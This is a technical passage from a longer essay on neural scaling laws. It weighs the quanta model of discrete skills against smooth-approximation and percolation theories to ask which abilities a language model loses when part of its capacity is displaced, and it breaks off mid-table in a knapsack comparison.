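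The evidence for the SoftQ law comes from a grid of 20 cases, which combine five model sizes (72 million to 1.4 billion parameters) with four data sets (100 to 400 million distinct tokens). For each case, the researchers searched for the best number of passes over the data, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values). The SoftQ law's typical error (root mean square) was 0.008 nats, against 0.027 for the Hoffmann formula, which has the same number of constants. When the researchers fitted both formulas to the three smaller data sets and predicted the loss on the largest, the errors were 0.006 and 0.031. On an independent grid by Kim and colleagues, the errors were 0.008 and 0.040.

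Two networks with almost the same loss can differ tenfold in how much their loss would rise if extra reasoning displaced a tenth of their parameters. In this grid, the fitted law gives a loss of about 3.34 nats both for a network with 72 million parameters trained on 400 million distinct tokens and for one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million. The displacement would raise the loss by 0.030 nats in the small network, where w is 65%, and by 0.003 nats in the large one, where w is 6%.

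The measurements are also evidence against completely free capacity. With only 100 million distinct tokens, going from 664 million to 1.4 billion parameters still reduced the loss from 3.37 to 3.34 nats, even though the larger network had 14 parameters per distinct token. This gain required careful training. When networks were trained on the text for only one pass, the larger ones mostly did worse, and the loss rose from 4.87 nats at 72 million parameters to 5.30 at 1.4 billion. A badly trained network may therefore have plenty of unused capacity.

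The constants of the SoftQ law are much less certain than its predictions. The floor E was 0.31 nats on the full grid, nearly zero without the largest data set, and 2.44 on Kim and colleagues' grid. The sharpness ρ was about 0.8 in the first two fits and 1.4 in the third, and all of these values mean a very gradual transition. The grid is also tiny by commercial standards, and data were so scarce that most networks were trained on the same text at least 16 times.

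Videau and colleagues found a similar interaction with far more evidence. They used 404 published training runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens, and a grid of over a hundred runs of their own. Before choosing a formula, they estimated directly from the published runs how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of training data. More data made extra parameters more valuable almost everywhere, an interaction that the Hoffmann formula leaves out.

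Their Skaling law adds a single exponent, k, to the Hoffmann formula:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, the Skaling law reduces to the Hoffmann formula. The SoftQ law has the same shape as the Skaling law, but ties the exponents together as the quanta model requires instead of leaving them free. Videau and colleagues estimated k at 0.41 and 0.31 on the two main grids. For three runs well beyond their own grid, with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters, the average error was 5.2% under the Hoffmann formula and 0.7% under the Skaling law. In a similar test on the published runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On code, and on the original measurements of Hoffmann and colleagues, k was closer to 1, and the Skaling law and the Hoffmann formula did about equally well.

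Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) tested both laws independently in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They fitted the laws to models of 48 million to 983 million parameters, then predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0056 nats for the Skaling law and 0.0174 for the Hoffmann formula. The value of k was again about 0.41. They caution that it is unclear whether such laws hold at much larger scales. Even the smaller error, for a model less than twice the size of the largest one fitted, is nearly four times the 0.0015 nats estimated for a trillion-parameter network that loses a tenth of its capacity.

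The newer laws also raise that estimate. With unlimited data, the Skaling constants from Meta's own grid give a trillion-parameter network a reducible loss of about 0.23 nats instead of 0.042, mainly because the fitted floor is lower. Displacing a tenth of the network's capacity would then raise the loss by about 0.006 nats, four times as much as before. Videau and colleagues warn against taking the lower floor literally, since none of the runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off.

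The exponents also change. In the Skaling law with unlimited data, the reducible loss falls as N to the power −kα. The value of kα is 0.13 and 0.23 for the two main grids and 0.20 for the models of Ajroldi and colleagues. The SoftQ fit to its full grid gives an exponent of 0.14. All four values are between the 0.076 and 0.34 in the tables. With an exponent of 0.20, the rarest tenth of a million skills would matter on about one token in 830, and losing a random tenth would raise the loss about 80 times as much as losing the rarest tenth.

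## What is lost if a network is a smooth approximation instead?

The quanta model explains the scaling law with skills that a network either has or lacks. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derive the same kind of power law without assuming such skills. They treat a network as a smooth approximation to some complicated function, which a larger network approximates more closely. A network like this has no separate skills to lose when its capacity shrinks, so the loss must take another form.

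### Dividing up the data manifold

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but nearly all such lists look like static. Real photographs occupy a small, lower-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs. This part is called the data manifold, and its dimension, d, is roughly the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network maps its inputs onto this manifold, uses its parameters to divide the manifold into small regions, and makes a simple approximation within each region.

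In their toy version, the manifold is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the network divides it into N smaller cubes with sides of length s. It takes s^−d small cubes to fill the large one, so

N = s^−d, or s = N^(−1/d)

Suppose the network fits a flat (linear) function within each small cube. A smooth function is almost flat over a short distance, and the remaining gap, which comes from curvature, is proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, which gives

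L ∝ N^(−4/d)

and so α ≈ 4/d. Flat pieces are a reasonable assumption for networks made of ReLUs, simple units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger, because such networks compute functions made of flat pieces. The number 4 also applies to the loss of a language model. When the errors in its predicted probabilities are small, the loss above the floor is proportional to their square.

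Halving s divides the error by 16, but it takes 2^d times as many parameters. That is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. An α of 0.34 corresponds to about 12 dimensions, and an α of 0.076 to about 53.

Strictly, 4/d is a lower limit on α, because some functions are easier to approximate than their dimension suggests. If a function is the sum of a part that depends on three inputs and a part that depends on six others, a network can approximate the two parts separately. The six-dimensional part then sets the exponent, although the manifold has nine dimensions.

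### Tests on artificial data, images and text

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan generated random "teacher" networks whose output depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate them. They measured α from how quickly the students' loss fell with size. To estimate d, they used the activity in a student's last hidden layer and compared each data point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances tend to be more similar in higher dimensions. The measurements of α and d agreed closely, with 4/α almost equal to d.

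The theory also worked for sums of teachers. One teacher with three inputs had a measured dimension of 2.98 and a 4/α of 3.3, and for one with six inputs the values were 5.31 and 4.9. When Sharma and Kaplan added such teachers, the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the separate dimensions, but 4/α stayed close to the largest separate dimension.

For small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, 4/α again matched d quite well. On three other image sets, the loss didn't follow a power law as clearly. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the theory from network size to the amount of training data, with d in the same role. They found that their student networks followed the 4/d rule, but called the relationship "less clear" for standard image sets. They also found that the theory stops applying once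 a network is very wide for its data. The small part of the loss that still depends on size then falls in proportion to 1/width, whatever the dimension.

The theory fits language poorly. Sharma and Kaplan used the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues, which implies 53 dimensions, but they found at least 90 when they measured the activity of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This is consistent with 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, but the two values are far from equal. Their method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates higher numbers, so the true gap may be larger.

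The exponent they used probably also makes the theory look better than it is. The theory concerns the loss above the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.34 to that part, which implies only 12 dimensions. The newer fits, with exponents of 0.13 to 0.23, imply 17 to 31 dimensions.

Sharma and Kaplan got the figure of 90 from the last tokens of 10,000 different texts. When they used 1,024 tokens from a single passage instead, the dimension was only about 7. This difference is a clue to what might be wrong. They concluded that a single number may not describe the data manifold of language well.

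Later work hasn't settled the matter. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) still defends 4/d as a lower bound. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d, which halves every implied dimension, and describes the resulting figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model. They derive an exponent from the statistics of text, and it matches their experiments well, but it describes scaling with the amount of data, not with the size of the network.

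### Slightly worse at everything

If extra reasoning displaces a fraction f of the parameters, the network has fewer regions, so each must be larger. The sides of the small cubes grow by a factor of (1 − f)^(−1/d). Since the error is proportional to s⁴, it rises everywhere by a factor of

(1 − f)^(−4/d) = (1 − f)^−α

which is the average penalty that the scaling law gives. With 12 dimensions and f at 10%, the sides get only 0.9% longer, and the error rises by the same 3.6% as before.

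The total penalty is the same, but the two models spread it differently. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter network that loses a tenth of its capacity, the quanta model puts the whole penalty on one token in 3,600, where the loss rises by 5.5 nats. If the approximation gets evenly coarser instead, the loss on every token rises by about 0.0015 nats, so every ability gets very slightly worse but none disappears.

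Even so, the harm can build up over a long answer. Suppose a task has only one acceptable answer, 100 tokens long. If the loss on each token rises by 0.0015 nats, the network's chance of generating that answer falls by 14%.

Bahri and colleagues study a simplified version of the theory using linear models, in which the function to learn is a weighted sum of fixed patterns. If the importance of the patterns falls as rank^−(α+1), the loss falls as N^−α. The quanta model has the same two power laws, with skills in place of patterns. A linear model that kept only the most important patterns would also drop the least important ones first as it shrank. But a pattern can extend over the whole manifold, so dropping one may blur fine detail everywhere without removing any particular subject.

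### Common and rare regions

The toy model assumes that the data are spread evenly over the manifold. In real text, some regions come up far more often than others. Suppose region i accounts for a fraction w_i of tokens, and the network reduces the error there to N_i^−a by giving it N_i parameters. The average loss is

Σ_i w_i N_i^−a

and the N_i must add up to N. At the best split, moving a parameter from one region to another can't reduce the loss, so the last parameter in every region must save the same amount. That amount is a·w_i·N_i^−(a+1), which gives

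N_i ∝ w_i^(1/(1+a))

Regions that come up more often get more parameters, but less than proportionally. If a is 0.34, a region that comes up 1,000 times as often as another gets about 173 times as many parameters, and its error is about 5.8 times lower.

If the total shrinks to (1 − f)N parameters, the best split takes the same fraction from every region, so every region's error rises by the same factor, (1 − f)^−a. But the rare region had the larger error to begin with, so its loss per use rises 5.8 times as much as the common region's. As in the quanta model, people who rely on rare knowledge are the worst affected, but their answers get slightly worse instead of failing completely. The common region still accounts for 173 times as much of the total penalty, because it is used so much more.

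The formula must fail for extremely rare regions. As N_i approaches zero, N_i^−a grows without limit, but the loss from learning nothing about a region is bounded. Below a certain frequency, a region isn't worth any parameters. So even under a smooth theory, uneven data leaves some subjects that the network doesn't learn.

### Many clusters or one manifold

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines the two theories in a single model using percolation theory, a branch of physics. Percolation theory studies grids on which a random fraction p of the sites are filled, and neighbouring filled sites form clusters. If p is below a critical value, p_c, all the clusters are finite. Above p_c, one cluster spans the whole grid and contains most of the filled sites. At p_c, the cluster sizes follow a power law.

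In Brill's model, the sites are possible inputs, and two neighbours are connected if the same behaviour is right for both. A cluster is then a set of inputs that a single function can handle. Writing Python code and choosing chess moves, for example, might belong to different clusters. The network approximates each cluster's function smoothly. If the kth largest cluster has a size proportional to k^−(α+1) and its error falls as n_k^−a, where n_k is the capacity it receives, the best split is

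n_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)/(a+1))

up to some cut-off rank, and zero beyond it. This is the split from the previous section, with the cut-off that it needed.

If p is well above p_c, one cluster dominates, and the network is a smooth approximation of the kind Sharma and Kaplan describe. If p is at or below p_c, there are many clusters, and the outcome depends on whether a or α is larger. The exponent a measures how quickly extra capacity improves a single cluster, and α measures how quickly the clusters become rarer. When a is much larger, the network soon handles a common cluster well, leaving capacity for the next one. Its loss then depends on how many clusters it has reached and falls as N^−α, as in the quanta model. When a is much smaller, extra capacity is more useful for further refining a few large clusters, and the loss falls as N^−a.

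Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how extreme the second case can be. They apply Brill's model to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many components. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold that the autoencoder could keep refining, and every other feature was all-or-nothing. When *a* was much smaller than α, an autoencoder with 100 million components found only 3 million features, because most of its components went to the manifold. If such a system lost some capacity, nearly all of it would come from the manifold rather than from rare features. They could not determine whether real autoencoders are in this regime. Some of their more realistic artificial manifolds stopped absorbing components very early, which suggests that real autoencoders may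 not be.

When a is larger than α, Brill's model has the same exponent as the quanta model, but it spreads the increase in loss differently across clusters. Suppose a is 1, α is 0.34, and the network has reached a million clusters. In Brill's formulas, displacing a tenth of the capacity lowers the cut-off by a tenth, so the network gives up its 100,000 rarest clusters. It had barely begun to learn those, so the loss on them hardly rises. Each of the other 900,000 clusters loses about 7% of its capacity, and the error on it rises by about 7%. The average loss rises by only 3.6%, because about half of that loss comes from clusters that the network never reached.

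In this example, the loss on any token rises by at most 7% of the difference between complete ignorance and perfect knowledge. In the quanta model, it rises by the whole difference on tokens that depend on a dropped skill. Brill notes that networks in his model learn quanta "gradually in parallel", which is why the rarest ones are only half-learned. The 7% limit depends on capacity being finely divisible. If a cluster needs a sizeable block of parameters before the network can handle it at all, the network can fail suddenly, as in the quanta model.

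Percolation theory also predicts the exponents. On a high-dimensional grid at p_c, α is 1 and the clusters have four dimensions, so a network made of flat pieces has a = 4/4 = 1, which is on the border between the two regimes. But an α of 1 is about three times the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. Brill suggests that a network's usable capacity may grow more slowly than its parameter count. If it is proportional to the network's width, the predicted exponent for Hoffmann and colleagues' models is 0.387, much closer to the measured value, but this is a conjecture.

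The experimental support comes only from artificial data. Brill simulated clusters and fitted them with a method that predicts each value from the nearest known example, not with a neural network. He tried 2,000 random ways of dividing a capacity of 500 units among the clusters, and the best were close to the predicted split. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, did train neural networks on such data and found that the networks' activity reflects how clusters divide into smaller ones, but they did not vary the networks' size.

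For language, Brill leans towards many separate clusters, because language models can do many different things. Sharma and Kaplan's measurements seem to fit this, since a single passage could lie in one low-dimensional cluster while a large collection of texts covers many. But the distinction may not be sharp. In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025), Brill points out that large clusters contain smaller clusters, which may contain still smaller ones. So what looks like one skill at a coarse scale might contain many separate skills.

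### Neurons shared in proportion

An ideal network would use the best split. *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines what small trained networks do. It treats neurons as a resource that the parts of a task compete for.

They first trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute x², with a penalty that discouraged it from using more neurons than it needed. They varied the number of neurons it used by changing the weight of the task relative to the penalty. The error was roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of neurons in use, so a was about 1.

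They then trained a network to square two separate numbers, with three times as much weight on the first. As the total number of neurons in use changed, the ratio of neurons between the two tasks stayed at about 2.35. The best ratio according to the formula is √3, or about 1.73, so the network used a somewhat larger share of its neurons for the more important task than was optimal. Other weights gave different ratios, which also stayed constant as the total changed. In a task with two steps, where the first fed into the second, the number of active neurons also grew together in all the layers.

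Song and colleagues propose that this holds generally, so doubling a network's width doubles the number of neurons for every subtask. By the same rule, a network with a tenth fewer neurons would have a tenth fewer for each subtask. Every subtask's error would rise by about 11%, but no subtask would disappear. However, they compared separately trained networks, each of which could reach its own best arrangement. They did not remove neurons from a trained network or make it use some of them for something else.

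Their model also gives an exponent for language models. If depth grows in step with width n, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of n, so a loss proportional to 1/n is proportional to N^(−1/3). That exponent is close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, but Song and colleagues say the match "could be a pure coincidence". The derivation assumes that extra depth adds parameters without reducing the loss. If so, developers could get a steeper exponent of 1/2 by making networks wider but not deeper.

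Proportional sharing may not hold when a network has many more tasks than it has room for. Song and colleagues studied networks with neurons to spare, where each neuron served only one task. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses a simplified model in which each task is a direction in parameter space. With 10 dimensions and up to 100 tasks, the directions have to overlap, and progress on one task can undo progress on another. Some tasks were never learned, and a few ended up worse than random guessing because they conflicted with more common ones. In a network that crowded, the harm to an ability depends on how often it is used and which other abilities it conflicts with.

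## Do language models really consist of such skills?

The average penalty is the same whether a smaller network drops its rarest skills or gets slightly worse at everything, so a scaling law can't show which happens. Finding out requires evidence about what networks learn. The clearest support for separate skills comes from artificial tasks that researchers built from such skills, and the evidence from language models is more mixed.

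### A task made of 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on multitask sparse parity, the parity puzzle that Nam and colleagues later used. Their version had 500 subtasks, each based on three randomly chosen bits out of 100. With α at 0.4, the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps, with 20,000 examples in each step. On each subtask, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Even the rarest subtask came up about once per step, or about 200,000 times in a full run, so a narrow network that never learned it probably lacked room rather than examples.

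On this task, then, a smaller network mostly lacks the rarest skills, though the order of rarity holds only roughly. The results varied less smoothly with network size than with the amount of data, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns. Near the cut-off, a smaller network might therefore lack a skill that is slightly more common than one it has.

The exponents matched less well than the order. With α at 0.4, the loss should have fallen with training steps as S^−0.29, but it fell as S^−0.45. One reason is that the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected. Learning time scaled as p_k^−0.81 instead of 1/p_k, so a subtask that was 1,000 times rarer took only about 270 times as long. By itself, this would change the exponent only to −0.35. Some of the remaining difference may come from the small number of subtasks, since the curve must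 steepen as the network runs out of subtasks to learn.

For network size, the measured exponent was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. If language models behave the same way, their small exponents understate α. The frequency of skill use would then fall faster with rank than the exponents suggest, and the skills missing from a slightly smaller network would be even rarer.

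*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports a closer match on a similar parity task. Across ten network widths and three frequency distributions, the exponents for size were within 6% of the predicted values. The exponents for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted.

### Losses on single tokens

All these networks learned separate skills from data that consisted of separate skills. To see whether ordinary text gives similar results, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that only represent tokens. The exponent of 0.083 comes from the six smaller models, because the largest did not fit the trend.

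In the parity task, the loss on a subtask is usually close to either zero or 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing. The Pythia losses did not fall into two such groups. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats, meaning the model gave the right token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

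As model size increased, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if it depends on a single skill and polygenic if it depends on several. If the quanta model is right, most tokens in ordinary text are polygenic.

If several skills contribute to a prediction, losing one would harm that prediction less than the basic model implies. With five skills contributing equally, for example, losing one would remove a fifth of their combined benefit. A smaller network would still lack the same skills, provided that their benefits simply add up, because a skill's value depends on how much it reduces the total loss, not on how that reduction is spread across tokens. But users would notice slightly worse predictions on more tokens instead of complete failures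 on a few, which is closer to what the smooth theory predicts.

A gradual curve is compatible with discrete skills. In *Neural Dynamics*, a network learned 32 parity tasks, each combining its own rule with one shared by all the tasks. On one task, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own rule, then fell again when it learned the shared rule. With dozens of such steps, the curve would look smooth. But it would also look smooth with no steps at all, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

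A sudden drop in loss is not proof of a discrete skill either. Michaud and colleagues had only one model of each size, and they point out that some drops could be noise. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* gives an idea of how large that noise could be. It compares two networks with 1.4 billion parameters that were trained on the same text, though one was also trained on copies with some tokens hidden. Their average losses differed by only 0.03 nats, but the second network's loss was at least one nat lower on 6.6% of tokens and at least one nat higher on 5.4%. If a modest change in training can cause such differences between networks of the same size, a one-nat drop on a single token between two sizes is weak evidence that the larger model has learned a new skill.

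### Sorting tokens by gradient

If a language model consists of skills, we should be able to find them and count how often it uses each one. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this with gradients. The gradient for a token has one number for each parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss on that token. If a network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. An algorithm can therefore sort tokens into clusters by the angles between their gradients, and each cluster may correspond to a skill.

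They clustered 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the right token a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the same text. Many of the clusters made sense. One contained different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, but the reason for predicting it was usually consistent within the cluster. When they applied the method to a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a", and another of commas after phrases such as "One day".

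Between ranks 100 and 1,000, cluster sizes fell with rank to the power −1.24. An exponent of 0.083 predicts −1.08. Michaud and colleagues consider the two numbers compatible because they estimate the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more. But when they applied the same method to the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1, an error of 0.3.

The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish between quite different tails. The exponent of 0.35 from the corrected Hoffmann formula predicts a slope of −1.35, which is also within 0.2 of the measured value. In the earlier example of a million skills, that exponent would mean failing on about 1% of tokens instead of about a third.

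The clusters are also not direct evidence about the skills a smaller network would lose, because they come from tokens that a very small model already predicts well and so represent some of the most common skills in the language. A skill that comes up once in a million tokens has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. One can conclude that rare skills follow the same power law only by assuming that the pattern continues far beyond the measured range.

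### Do the exponents fit together?

The quanta model also makes a prediction that can be tested without identifying any skills. The exponent for data or training steps should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for size.

| Source of the exponents | Exponent for size | Predicted exponent for data or steps | Measured exponent for data or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
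| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Pythia models | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |

When Michaud and colleagues published their model in 2023, the Hoffmann exponents slightly supported it, because they were closer to its prediction than to the equal exponents that some other theories predict. The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues hardly changed the exponent for size, but it removed that support by making the exponent for data the larger of the two. Michaud and colleagues had also compared exponents from many earlier studies and concluded that the results were too messy to support or contradict the model.

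The model can fit the corrected values if skills differ in how many examples they require. *Neural Dynamics* shows that if the number of examples needed for skill k is proportional to k^δ, the exponent for data is α/(1+α+δ). The corrected values require δ to be about −0.4, which means the millionth skill would need only about 1/250 as many examples as the first. This might be true if rare skills reuse parts of common ones, and it would mean that when a large network lacks a rare skill, the cause is more likely to be too little room than too few examples. But if δ can be chosen freely, the model could explain almost any pair of exponents, so the match would no longer be evidence for it.

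### Are sudden improvements real?

Researchers disagree about whether large models acquire new abilities suddenly. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises gradually from 50% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 35%. On a graph this could look like a new ability, although the model has only improved steadily. If all apparent jumps arise this way, a slightly smaller network would not completely lack any skill that the larger one has.

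The argument means that jumps in test scores are poor evidence for discrete skills. It doesn't apply directly to the sharp per-token curves from Pythia, because the loss on a token is already a continuous measure.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found jumps that remain under a continuous measure, but whether a given network makes the jump partly depends on chance. They trained hundreds of small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token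 of the answer.

The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds. No network with a single layer learned to add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs first appeared at three layers. A skill may therefore need a certain depth as well as a certain number of parameters. If extra reasoning occupied whole layers, the network could lose abilities that one would not expect it to lose from the parameter count alone.

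To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took the open language model Qwen2.5 and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 copies with different random values for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 500-million-parameter version scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still close to zero and the other scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. This split also appeared in the loss and was statistically significant. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter version did so consistently with only 10% questions.

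These results support the idea that networks either have certain skills or lack them, but they also suggest that the cut-off between the skills a network learns and those it doesn't is not sharp. If extra reasoning took up some of a network's capacity, it would lower the chance of learning each skill near the cut-off, and two otherwise identical networks could lose different ones. The main skill in the Qwen2.5 experiment was answering in the right format, which is not obscure knowledge, so it is uncertain whether rare facts behave the same way.

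### Do models learn skills in the same order?

The quanta model's second hypothesis is that networks learn skills in a common order. If so, this order should show which skills a smaller network is likely to lack. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested the hypothesis with 91 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital, or translating a word and writing the result backwards. They studied openly available models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and used copies saved during training to find when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task.

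Different models learned the tasks in quite similar orders. At an accuracy threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by changes of case and word form, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic. Tasks that combined two simpler ones usually came no earlier than their parts, though 22 of 76 came before at least one of them.

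The agreement depends on the definition of when a model has learned a task. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached half or 80% of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They suggest this measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach 80% of a poor score without being able to do the task. However, they put all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order, so tasks that no model learned would make the orders look more similar than they are.

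If the order in which models learn tasks also applies to size, a smaller network would mostly lack the tasks learned late, and these look difficult rather than rare. The study didn't measure how often each skill appears in the training text, so it can't separate difficulty from rarity. It also describes when a model learns a task, not how much room the task needs. A skill could come late because it needs many examples, yet take up few parameters once learned. None of these comparisons took capacity away from a trained network, as pruning does.

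To explain the order in which a network learns skills, *Neural Dynamics* derives a priority for each skill by dividing its use frequency by its difficulty, which depends on what the network has already learned. In a test with 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, the network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, but frequency didn't completely determine the order (the rank correlation was 0.80). When skills differ in difficulty, a network could learn a rare but easy one before a common but hard one.

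The same paper also looks for skills in a small transformer that converts numbers to English, such as 346 to "three hundred forty six". The researchers extracted 13 candidate skills from the transformer's training and built a simplified model from them. This model had 36% of the transformer's parameters and matched its predictions 85% of the time. In a more detailed breakdown into 22 skills, those learned later tended to be less frequent, as the theory predicts, and involved more of the network. Dropping one of these rare skills might therefore free more room than dropping a common one. But number names follow a short set of rules, and the researchers note that they have not tested the method on natural language.

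### From word frequencies to scaling laws

Another line of work asks whether the statistics of language alone could produce the scaling law. Zipf's law, a regularity that linguists noticed over a century ago, is that the kth most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, starts from a slightly steeper version, in which the frequency is proportional to k^(−1/h) for some h below 1, and derives limits on how fast the loss can fall:

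1. Rare words keep turning up for the first time, so the number of different words in a text of t words grows as t^h. Linguists call this Heaps' law.
2. If each new word or fact contains some information that the earlier text didn't reveal, the total information in the text has a part that also grows as t^h. This is Hilberg's hypothesis.
3. A predictor that has read only part of the text, or can store only a limited amount of information, must be missing some of this. Its loss can therefore fall no faster than a certain power of data or size.

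For the second step, Dębowski uses an artificial text much like the data for Hutter's table. Each token consists of an item number and one bit about that item, and this bit never changes. If 1/h equals α+1, the limits are α/(α+1) for data and α for size. These are the exponents of the quanta model, but here they are upper limits and hold for a wider range of data.

Estimates from compressing large collections of text put h at about 0.8, which limits the exponents to 0.2 for data and 0.25 for size. Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of 0.095 and 0.076, well below these limits, while Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.28 and 0.34, which exceed them. Dębowski suggests that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of how much information a network stores, and doubts that theory can fully explain why the measured exponents vary so much.

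The derivation limits how much information a small network can hold, but not which information. A network that stored a poor selection of facts would satisfy the theorem just as well as one that stored the most common ones. The missing information also doesn't have to consist of skills, because the arbitrary spellings of rare words could produce the same statistics.

Scaling with data may not require separate items. Cagnetta and colleagues predict the exponent for data from two measurements of text: how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The predicted exponent is the first rate divided by twice the second. On this account, a network trained on less data would make less use of distant context, which could affect many subjects at once. The theory doesn't address what a network with fewer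 parameters would lack.

### A hypothesis that is hard to refute

The quanta hypothesis can explain most results after the fact. If the loss on a token drops suddenly, we can say the token depends on one skill, and if it falls gradually, that it depends on several. If the exponents don't match, the skills may differ in size or in the number of examples they need. In *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud acknowledges the lack of an experiment that could falsify the hypothesis, and falls back on a "weak quanta hypothesis".

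Some researchers use the quanta model as a working theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to explain why hybrid language models, which can do some synthetic tasks that less expressive designs can't, also learn ordinary text more efficiently. The SoftQ law, which the quanta model inspired, fits results from training on scarce data better than either the Hoffmann formula or Michaud's stricter one. But these results concern average loss, which a smooth theory without discrete skills could also explain.

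A weaker hypothesis, that only factual knowledge is all-or-nothing, may be enough to predict some of what a smaller network would lack. Facts are plausibly like this because a network that doesn't know the name of a village usually can't work it out. If the hypothesis is right, a smaller network could lose some rare facts completely while its grammar and style got very slightly worse.

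## Are the rarest skills really the cheapest to give up?

Even if some knowledge is all-or-nothing, a network that runs short of room might not give up its rarest knowledge first. The argument for that order depends on all skills being the same size, no skill relying on another, and each skill having its own parameters. Language models probably violate all three assumptions, but some violations matter much more than others.

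### Skills of different sizes

Choosing skills for a network with limited room is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker picks the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. The hiker shouldn't simply leave out the least valuable item, because a slightly more valuable one may fill half the bag. What matters is value for the space taken, which for a network is the value per parameter. Compare two skills:

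| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Use frequency | 1 in 10,000 tokens | 1 in 10 million tokens |
| Loss saved per use | 1 nat | 2 nats |
| Parameters needed | 1 million | 100 |
| Reduction in average loss | 0.0001 nats | 0.0000002 nats |
| Value per parameter | 1 × 10^−10 nats | 20 × 10^−10 nats |

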